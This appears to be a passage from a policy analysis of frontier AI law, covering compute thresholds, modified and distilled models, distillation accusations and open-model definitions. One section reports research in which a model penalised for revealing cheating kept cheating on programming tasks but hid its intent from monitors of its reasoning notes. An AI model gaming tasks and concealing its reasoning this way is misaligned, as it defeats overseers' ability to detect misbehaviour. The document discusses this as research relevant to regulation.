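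A capability ban is also hard to apply to training because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A developer could start a lawful training run and finish with an unlawful model. The sponsors' answer is a temporary pause on advanced AI development. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until a federal regulator has established safety rules. The regulator would then monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause is a reasonable way to deal with the timing problem, but developers would need to know what "advanced" means from the first day, and the summary doesn't define it.

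The ban on circumvention would make it riskier to split a project between companies or relabel a system. But enforcing it with long prison sentences may invite legal challenges, because American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague to give fair warning.

Reason reports that in November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. The clearest case is a model that designs and trains its successor without human involvement. But Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies already said AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. If an engineer at one of these companies accepts a model's correction to a training program, AI has also helped build better AI.

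A ban on AI assistance with AI research would stop companies from using ordinary coding assistants, but a ban on only fully automatic research would be easy to avoid, since a company could employ someone to approve each step without really checking it. A workable text would probably have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as choosing experiments or starting a large run, and require records showing that they did. Scher and colleagues propose to enforce their limits on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which would help to reveal whether the approval was genuine.

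### Limits on training material

Some rules depend on what a developer trains a model on. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies that prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit falls to 10^24 for systems trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Biden's order made a similar distinction, with a general limit of 10^26 and a limit of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower figures reflect the fear that a fairly small specialised model could help someone design a biological weapon.

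The word "primarily" is the weak point. Suppose a company spends 4.5 × 10^24 operations training a model on DNA and then 5 × 10^24 on ordinary text. Less than half of the training is now on biological data, and the total is below 10^25, so the company could argue that neither limit applies, even though the added text did not reduce the amount of DNA training. A rule that counted only the operations spent on biological data would close this gap, but developers would need to keep separate records for each kind of data.

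Developers have also made commitments about reasoning traces, the notes a model writes while working towards an answer. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it said it couldn't train "policy compliance or user preferences" into these notes if it wanted to read them for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the danger by penalising a model when its notes revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the notes.

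A promise not to "train on" reasoning traces is ambiguous. It could mean that the developer won't reward or penalise a model for what its traces contain, or that it won't use traces as examples for a model to imitate. A company that made only the first promise could collect an older model's traces, delete every one that looked suspicious and train a new model on the rest. This would keep the promise, but the new model might still learn to write reassuring traces. Even a company that made both promises would affect the traces by rewarding good final answers, because the same weights produce the traces and the answers. To rule that out, the company would have to stop rewarding final answers altogether.

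The main argument against such promises is that they rule out training that can help. Baker and colleagues found that mild pressure on the notes could make a model both more capable and better behaved. They still suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat worse models to keep the notes trustworthy. That tradeoff makes the most sense while monitors depend heavily on the notes, but outsiders can't check whether a company is keeping its promise without seeing how it rewards its models.

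A company that breaks the promise by accident also has no easy remedy, since it can't simply delete the effect of certain data from the weights. The Commission faced a similar problem with the AI Act's rules on copyright and training data. For models already on the market before August 2025, it doesn't require developers to retrain the model or remove what it has learned where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the omission. A promise about reasoning traces could include the same duty, with a deadline and an estimate of how much of the training the mistake affected.

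## When does a modified model become a new model?

Developers and their customers keep changing models after the main training run. They fine-tune them, add features, publish the weights and sometimes remove the safeguards. If the law treats the result as a new model, someone must provide new documents, tests or reports. Otherwise, the old ones still apply, however much the model has changed.

The EU's AI Act recognises that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models" but doesn't specify when this happens. The European Commission based its answer on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third compute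 test to indicate when that has happened.

### How the one-third rule works

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and anyone else who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 2 × 10^25. Company B fine-tunes the model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and company C then modifies B's version with another 1.5 × 10^25. Neither becomes a provider, even though together they used half as much compute as A and either would have become one by doing all the work alone.

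C's threshold depends on which model counts as the original. If B's version does, C's threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 7.5 × 10^25 that version took. Each company in a chain could then add almost a third of all the compute used before it, and three companies could together multiply the compute by nearly (4/3)^3, or about 2.4, without any of them becoming a provider. The Commission could reply that its figure is only indicative and that the companies had together changed the model significantly, but it would still have to decide which one was the provider. It is also unclear what happens if B does both rounds itself, six months apart.

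The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Fine-tuning a model with twice as many parameters on the same text takes about twice as much compute, so a fixed threshold could cover a modification of a large model but not the same modification of a small one. Under the relative rule, the number of parameters cancels out, so the test is roughly whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the original developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion.

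The drawback is that companies can make larger unreported changes when the original model is larger. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.9 × 10^25 operations is well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk and has its heaviest duties for models. A company that uses the same amount to modify A's model has no duties as a model provider. If A had used 6 × 10^26 operations, others could have added almost 2 × 10^26 without taking on these duties, which is nearly twice California's threshold for a frontier model.

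Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. If B can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is any other general-purpose model. For A's model, the substitute is a sixth of the limit that would apply if B knew A's compute. B therefore has a good reason to produce an estimate, and a high one, because a higher estimate lets B use more compute before the modified model counts as new.

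When a modification to an ordinary model crosses the threshold, the modifier becomes a new provider with fairly light duties, since the paperwork covers only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A start-up that brings an open model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 operations adds only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third rule doesn't make it a provider. The original developer never made a model above the threshold, so it is unclear who, if anyone, owes the systemic-risk duties. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg, reports that the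 Commission's consultation document would have closed this gap by also making a modifier a provider if the combined compute first crossed 10^25. The final guidelines' section on modifiers omits this test.

### When the original developer makes the change

If A itself adds 3 × 10^25 operations, the result is not a new model, because the Commission counts a provider's own later changes as part of the same model. A must still update its documentation and keep assessing systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg report that the consultation document instead used the one-third threshold to separate a developer's new models from new versions of old ones.

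The change could affect which deadline applies. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies this deadline to them "throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer could therefore keep upgrading an old model and claim the 2027 deadline for every upgrade, while a competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply straight away.

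### Small changes with large effects

Fine-tuning A's trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, roughly a 300,000th of the threshold. That can be enough to change how the model behaves. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning caused "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour. Deliberate attacks, such as altering the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests, also tend to need little compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss a serious change in risk, though this evidence doesn't show that most small modifications are dangerous.

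The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and should cover them in its own risk assessment. That division of labour is sensible when the original is a systemic-risk model, but otherwise nobody has to make that assessment.

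The Commission could also treat a modification that used little compute as a new model on the grounds that it significantly changed the systemic risk. But the Commission's test for a general-purpose model expressly allows exceptions above and below the compute threshold, while its passage on modifications does not. A company that stayed far below the one-third threshold could therefore reasonably argue that it was entitled to rely on it.

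Some modifications may well cross the threshold. The Commission thought in 2025 that few did, but Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that post-training took 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1. That would be two-thirds of the compute used for pre-training, so an outside company that did post-training on the same scale would be well over the threshold.

### "Substantially modified" in California

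The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model but doesn't define the term or set a numerical threshold. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also issue the report but don't have to describe their criteria.

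A large developer could write in its framework that only a new pre-training run produces a new model, then spend a year on reinforcement learning and release the result without a report. This would be risky because the framework is public, so critics and the attorney general could see what the company had done. Courts are also to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A court could decide that the framework may explain how the company applies the phrase but can't exclude obvious cases.

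Leaving the criteria to the developer has the advantage of letting it use its own tests of dangerous abilities instead of relying on compute. But the developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, which discourages it from setting precise criteria. It could easily break a promise to report any model that scores five points higher on a particular biology test, while a promise to report "meaningful" changes would be much harder to enforce.

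### SB 1047's derivatives

California's vetoed bill used a fixed threshold that did not rise with the original model's training compute. Under AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of a late text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and become its developer. That threshold is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's fraction, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. A state agency could have revised the threshold from 2027.

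Smaller changes would have produced a "covered model derivative". This category also included exact copies, copies modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have had to test for the risks of later modifications. So someone would still have been responsible after a small modification, which isn't always true under the EU's rule. But developers that published their weights would have had some responsibility for changes made by strangers.

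The bill also covered companies that split a modification between them, because it defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If B and C had coordinated their work on a covered model, their contributions of 1.5 × 10^25 each would have combined to reach the compute threshold exactly. If C had simply found B's version online, each would have made only a derivative.

But a late amendment seems to have damaged the definition of a derivative. In June 2024, the definition covered any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The later text added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning costs to this clause as well as to the one for new covered models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a copy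 fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 operations, for $20 million, would have been a derivative, but one whose safeguards somebody had removed for $1,000 would not. A court might have rejected this reading, since it makes little sense to cover exact copies and expensively altered ones but not cheaply altered ones.

### The FRONTIER Act's "substantial modification"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights or adding a feature. Deploying a model with such a modification would require a new transparency report.

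Some changes involve no training. If a developer sells API access for a year and then publishes the weights, the model stays the same and the change uses no compute. It would also be hard to call this a "modified version" under SB 53. But the risk may be much higher, because anyone can now remove the safeguards.

The definition is weaker when a developer changes the model without changing how people access it. If A heavily retrains its model and serves the new weights through the same API, it could argue that its deployment hasn't changed. A regulator would then have to call the result a new model, a term the bill doesn't define, or treat the added abilities as a new feature. The definition is also somewhat circular, since a change counts only if it makes a risk assessment necessary. The bill would require a Commerce Department official to set criteria by regulation within 180 days of enactment,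 and those criteria would probably settle most of these cases.

Another problem is that the federal bill reuses its defined term in the rule for counting training compute, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". SB 53 uses "material modifications" in the equivalent rule. Because the federal bill defines "substantial modification" as a change in deployment, its compute count arguably leaves out other kinds of further training, such as expanding a model with new parameters. A separate term for the compute count would fix this.

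The table shows how all four texts apply to a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The EU's one-third threshold for this model is 4 × 10^25 operations.

| Change | EU guidelines | SB 53 | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company fine-tunes it with 3.5 × 10^25 operations | Probably not a new model | Disputed | New covered model if the cost exceeds $10 million | Disputed |
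| Another company cheaply removes its safeguards | Probably not a new model | Disputed | Derivative, unless the cost condition excludes it | Disputed |
| Its developer retrains it with 5 × 10^25 operations and keeps the same API | Same model | New report, on any plausible criteria | New covered model if the cost exceeds $10 million | Unclear |
| Its developer publishes the weights | Same model | Probably no new report | Published copies are derivatives | New report |

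### Airbnb and Qwen

The disputed entries depend on whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, shows why either answer is awkward. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and Alibaba's original training compute counted, Airbnb might become a large frontier developer under SB 53. It would then have to publish a catastrophic risk framework for its customer service model.

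If the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes a legal assistant, could use open weights to build products with near-frontier abilities and avoid the law. It may also be impossible to tell whether a model meets the threshold. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state can easily check whether the total exceeds 10^26.

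Curl thinks the statute seems to count the original compute. That is probably right for deciding whether Airbnb's version is a frontier *model*. But the California Legislature's definition of a frontier *developer* refers to computing power "the person has used", which suggests that Airbnb is not one. That reading would also exempt a company that took a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and added 9 × 10^25 of its own.

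Curl suggests a compromise: the state would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl admits that this would be ambiguous too. It is unclear whether it would cover Cursor, since its whole product depends on AI but other companies may have done most of the training. Under the act, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, though Curl assumes it can update the definition itself. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of the act would have let the attorney general make rules on these definitions.

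The FRONTIER Act sets numerical thresholds based on a similar idea. To count as a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A company that only fine-tunes a customer-service model is unlikely to spend that much, so it would avoid the heavier duties. But the transparency report requirement applies to frontier developers of any size, and it would still be uncertain whether Airbnb is one.

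### A test of compute and consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third rule and add a risk test. A modifier would become a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute, or if a structured review of the likely consequences showed a major new risk. They call this review consequence scanning and take it from engineering methods that rank possible failures by how severe, likely and detectable they are. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would normally pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would make the modifier a provider however little compute it used.

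They also considered a stricter rule that would count every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until thorough testing showed that its risks hadn't changed. That would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many smaller companies couldn't do the tests. Their compromise is more practical, and it makes the high compute threshold easier to defend because it no longer has to catch every risky modification.

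The main weakness is that the modifier reviews its own work. Somebody who removes safeguards on purpose is unlikely to declare the result a major risk. An honest company could also miss a problem, because emergent misalignment is hard to predict from the training data. Hacker and Holweg separately recommend keeping the original model and testing both versions, which would help because if only the modified version gives harmful answers, the modification is probably the cause. "Major" risk is still a vague standard, though, and companies would lose some of the certainty they get from the number.

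Compensation claims are another reason not to rely on the compute threshold alone. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, a company can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. It can be liable for certain kinds of harm caused by the part it changed. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same in both the directive and the AI Act. But the European Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability, so a court could find a modification substantial even if it used far less than a third of the original compute.

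### Relying on an earlier model's safety tests

A developer may also want to show that a model isn't very different from an earlier one, to avoid repeating expensive tests. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) allows this in some cases. Companies that sign the code normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for models shown to be "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. To qualify, the developer must show, among other things, that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says a model that is "similarly safe or safer" can also be exempt from the requirement to publish summaries of its safety documents.

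This is reasonable for minor updates, since repeating every outside test after each one would take up scarce evaluators' time, and they would learn little. But capability benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards still work. A version that no longer refuses harmful requests may score the same on mathematics and programming as the previous one. The comparison therefore needs to include tests of the safeguards.

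Small differences can also add up. If each new version scores 2% higher than the last, the tenth update will score about 22% higher than the original, even though no single update looked important. Comparing every version with the last one that outside evaluators tested would reveal the total change.

A company that crossed the one-third threshold on a systemic-risk model might try to use the same exemption by arguing that its version is as safe as the original. The argument would be awkward because the Commission set the threshold expecting a modification that large to significantly change the systemic risk.

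## Is a distilled model covered by the rules for the model it learned from?

Suppose a company trains a large model, the teacher, with 3 × 10^26 operations and collects its answers to ten million questions. The company then trains a smaller model, the student, first on ordinary text and then on those answers. Training the student takes 2 × 10^25 operations in total and costs $8 million. California and New York both treat the teacher as a frontier model because it exceeds their threshold of 10^26 operations. The student is far below that threshold, although it may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

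### How a student learns

The developer first sends prompts to the teacher and records its responses. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4%. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, usually by minimising −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The 4% is useful because the student learns from it that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Lima.

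An API customer typically receives only text, so the formula reduces to −log q for the token the teacher wrote. Each answer therefore carries less information, and the customer needs more of them.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that "distillation" traditionally meant training a student model on a stronger model's output probabilities. People now also use the word for training on the stronger model's written answers or reasoning traces. The stronger model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

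A developer that distils its own model has the weights and needs nobody's permission, while an outsider working through an API has usually agreed to terms that restrict what it can do with the model's outputs. Synthetic data is a wider category that covers any machine-made training material, including material made without a teacher model, such as arithmetic problems generated by a short script.

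Distillation is hard to separate from other ways of using one model to train another. A start-up might use another company's model to write practice questions and pay people to answer them, which few would call distillation. If the model also writes the answers, most people would. If it only grades the attempts of the start-up's own model, that model may never train on text the grader wrote, but it still learns to produce answers the grader scores highly.

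*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), by the think tank IAPS, notes that AI companies offer distillation services to customers, so some outsiders have permission to distill. Anyone who trains a model on recent web pages is probably training it on chatbot answers that other people posted, even without prompting a teacher model.

### The clause New York dropped

The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered some distilled models. According to Gluck, it defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The second was a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost of over $5 million. If the teacher's compute in the example cost the same per operation as the student's, training the teacher cost $120 million, and both models would have qualified.

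But the duties fell only on "large developers", defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that made both the teacher and the student would have spent $128 million and owed duties for both. An outsider that made the same student through an API would have spent only $8 million. It would have owed nothing, even though its student was a frontier model, and it could have made eleven more such models without passing $100 million.

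How much distillation it takes to "produce" a model is also debatable. Ten million teacher answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens. If the student also trained on 17 trillion tokens of ordinary text, those answers would be about 0.1% of its training material. A developer could argue that the student was an ordinary model with a little distillation at the end, even if that last stage made it good at hard problems.

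The New York State Senate's January 2026 amending bill, which led to the March law, repealed the whole article and adopted California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation. The 2025 text had also counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, with exceptions for training and evaluation. Under the new text, deployment requires a third party.

Together, these changes allow what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher. A developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never offers it to anyone, and sells a student below the threshold. A large developer would still have to cover the teacher in its safety framework and its confidential summaries on internal use. But it wouldn't have to produce a transparency report on either model, including the one people use.

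The table applies each set of rules to the example, assuming that the student goes on sale in the place concerned.

| Rules | The teacher's developer trains the student | An outsider trains the student through an API |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 text | Frontier model, with duties | Frontier model, but no duties |
| New York, 2026 text | Probably not a frontier model | Probably not a frontier model |
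| California, SB 53 | Probably not a frontier model | Probably not a frontier model |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |

The EU result has nothing to do with distillation. The student took more than 10^25 operations by itself, which is enough for the presumption.

If training the student had taken only 5 × 10^24 operations, its treatment under the EU AI Act would depend on whether the teacher's training also counted. A recital of the Act counts "synthetic data generation" towards the total, which most naturally means running the teacher, not training it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a teacher with 2 trillion parameters would need about 8 × 10^22 operations to write the answers, which barely changes the student's total. Adding the teacher's own training would raise that total to about 3 × 10^26, some sixty times the student's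 own compute.

Casper and colleagues read the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines as counting the compute used to train a teacher model toward the distilled model's total. The Commission's general rule, that compute counts if it contributed to a model's capabilities, supports this reading. But a developer could reasonably argue from the recital that only the compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts.

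### Is distilling a "material modification"?

The compute totals in California and New York include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A regulator could argue that the teacher is the preceding model and distillation is the modification. The student's total would then be 3.2 × 10^26 operations. The argument fits the purpose of the laws, because the student may have many of the abilities that made the teacher worth regulating.

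Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so calling it a modification of the teacher doesn't fit the wording well. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both alter a model's existing weights. The student's preceding foundation model is the student itself before it was trained on the teacher's answers, and the compute for that earlier version is already included in the 2 × 10^25.

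New York developers could also point out that the legislature removed a clause on distillation. The removal helps them less than it seems to, because the legislature replaced the entire article to match California's and may never have decided separately about student models.

An outsider has a further defence, which is that it has used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself and so isn't a frontier developer.

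The regulator has a much stronger argument if the student starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher. Developers sometimes remove part of a trained network and use distillation to restore the lost performance. The student then contains some of the teacher's weights, so its developer has modified the teacher in the ordinary sense. The law could therefore treat two students with the same abilities differently because one began with some of the teacher's weights and the other with random numbers.

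### Adding the teacher's compute

Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for accounting rules that ignore the teacher model's training, and they say the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines allow it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on answers from its more powerful R1 model. V3's widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out the compute spent on R1.

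Casper and colleagues' own rule counts the compute used in the whole project, including the teacher's. This works well for a company that distils its own model, because it knows how much compute the teacher used. It works less well for an outsider. Casper and colleagues accept estimates of the compute used by queries to a closed model, but the queries account for only a small part of the total. Their rule also exempts open resources, so an open-weight teacher's compute would not count towards its student's total.

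Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the distilled model can also make a rule cover far too much. A general-purpose model small enough for a phone might take 10^22 operations to train, but adding the compute of one frontier teacher would put its total above 10^26. New York's $5 million minimum sensibly left such models out, although $5 million keeps buying more compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two other fixes. The first would cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The second would divide the threshold for distilled models by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they estimate at up to about ten. Dividing by ten would make the threshold 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Either fix would cover the student in the example.

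The evidence for the tenfold figure is mixed. One distilled model, Orca, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and another, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of its teacher's. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model isn't necessarily as good. Only one set of the cited experiments compares distilled and ordinary models at equal performance, and there the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. "Up to" tenfold is fair as an upper limit, but applying the full tenfold figure to everyone would be harsh.

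The first fix requires the state to know which model was the teacher, which is often impossible. A student model's weights contain no list of its teachers, and developers may use many. The second fix avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the developer used distillation at all. But if training on web pages full of chatbot answers counts as distillation, the lower threshold will apply to nearly every new model.

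### What contracts forbid

American developers often prohibit customers from training other models on the answers they receive. Such a contract is easier to apply than a compute rule, because the developer can close an account without first proving what the customer trained. But it binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who buys other people's conversations may never have had an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes these purchases as still hard to stop.

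These contracts also have little to do with safety. A customer who pays for an authorised distillation service can end up with a model that has the same abilities as one distilled in breach of the contract.

Sokhansanj argues that existing law mostly doesn't support calling unauthorised distillation theft, although developers and politicians often call it that. Copyright protects AI output only where a person contributed enough to it, and ordinary answers are hard to call trade secrets when anyone with an account can get them. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking terms of service generally doesn't count as hacking, though using false identities to get back in after a ban might.

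Part of this argument may already be out of date. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the trade secret claim would be different if distillers could get a model's full non-public reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, US agencies listed extracting reasoning among the distillers' more advanced tactics. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic made a similar allegation in October and stopped users from editing conversation histories to get at the reasoning.

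### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). By then Fable had been available to the public for less than four weeks in total, so any answers from it probably entered K3's training late.

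The most detailed accusation is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development. The agencies say the companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

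The advisory uses "distillation" loosely. It lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI has published that model's weights for anyone to use. Its section on MiniMax mentions that the company used Claude Code to write and review software, which is the product's intended use. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

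China's government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. In the United States, Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Authors and artists are also suing American developers for training on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for those developers to complain about distillation.

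Sokhansanj also doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, since DeepSeek made so few of the reported exchanges and still has some of the country's best models. The doubt is reasonable, but the argument is not strong, because Anthropic could count only exchanges with its own models from accounts it had caught. A few well-chosen reasoning traces may also teach a student model more than millions of routine answers.

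### What the bills define

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with companies and look for ways to hold distillers accountable. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, including in making open models. A day earlier, a House committee had voted 43–0 for a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) and IAPS.

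The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) targets the "model extraction attack". As introduced, the bill defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or violate terms that specifically prohibit such use. Officials can infer the purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of the queries.

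This definition would exclude gpt-oss-20b, because it isn't a closed model. It might include MiniMax's programmers, if the software they wrote with Claude Code helped train a model. A company that buys a collection of old conversations could argue that it hasn't done any "querying". That gap may matter, because the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models.

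The bill would also treat the same conduct differently depending on nationality, because its "entity of concern" category covers only foreigners. A Canadian start-up that trained a spelling checker on a chatbot's answers, against the chatbot's terms, would fall into that category alongside DeepSeek, but an American company that did the same on a much larger scale would not.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. Under the bill, a developer could widen the scope of federal sanctions by editing its terms. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. That is a better definition for a law with serious penalties, because its meaning doesn't depend on what each company chooses to forbid. But a foreign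 company using its real name could distil a model on an enormous scale, in open breach of contract, and face only a lawsuit and a closed account.

IAPS, by contrast, would treat the listed companies as having taken part in trade secret theft, which would allow further sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that this approach could spread into ordinary trade secret law and give developers a new property right in their models' answers.

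According to Zhou, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. The list restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Later that month, two representatives announced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

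Both bills address how a developer gets the teacher model's answers, but neither would require anyone to test the student model or publish a report on what it can do.

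## What counts as an open model, and who answers for it after publication?

Companies usually call a model open if its developer has published the weights. The developer can also publish the code that trains and runs the model, the training data, documentation, and a licence setting out what people may do with it all. Most "open" releases consist of weights, some documentation and a licence, often with conditions attached.

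The definition of an open model matters legally mainly in the EU, where the AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation requirements. California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

### Two definitions of open source

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its *Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can withhold data it can't lawfully share, such as medical records, but must still describe that data.

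The EU exemption requires less disclosure. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A provider that qualifies doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training material because, as the European Commission notes in its guidelines, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about what it was trained on or how the provider handled copyright.

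| | Open Source Initiative | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Not required |
| Information on training data | Detailed enough to build an equivalent system | Only the summary that every provider owes |
| Use for any purpose | Required | Required, apart from proportionate safety limits |

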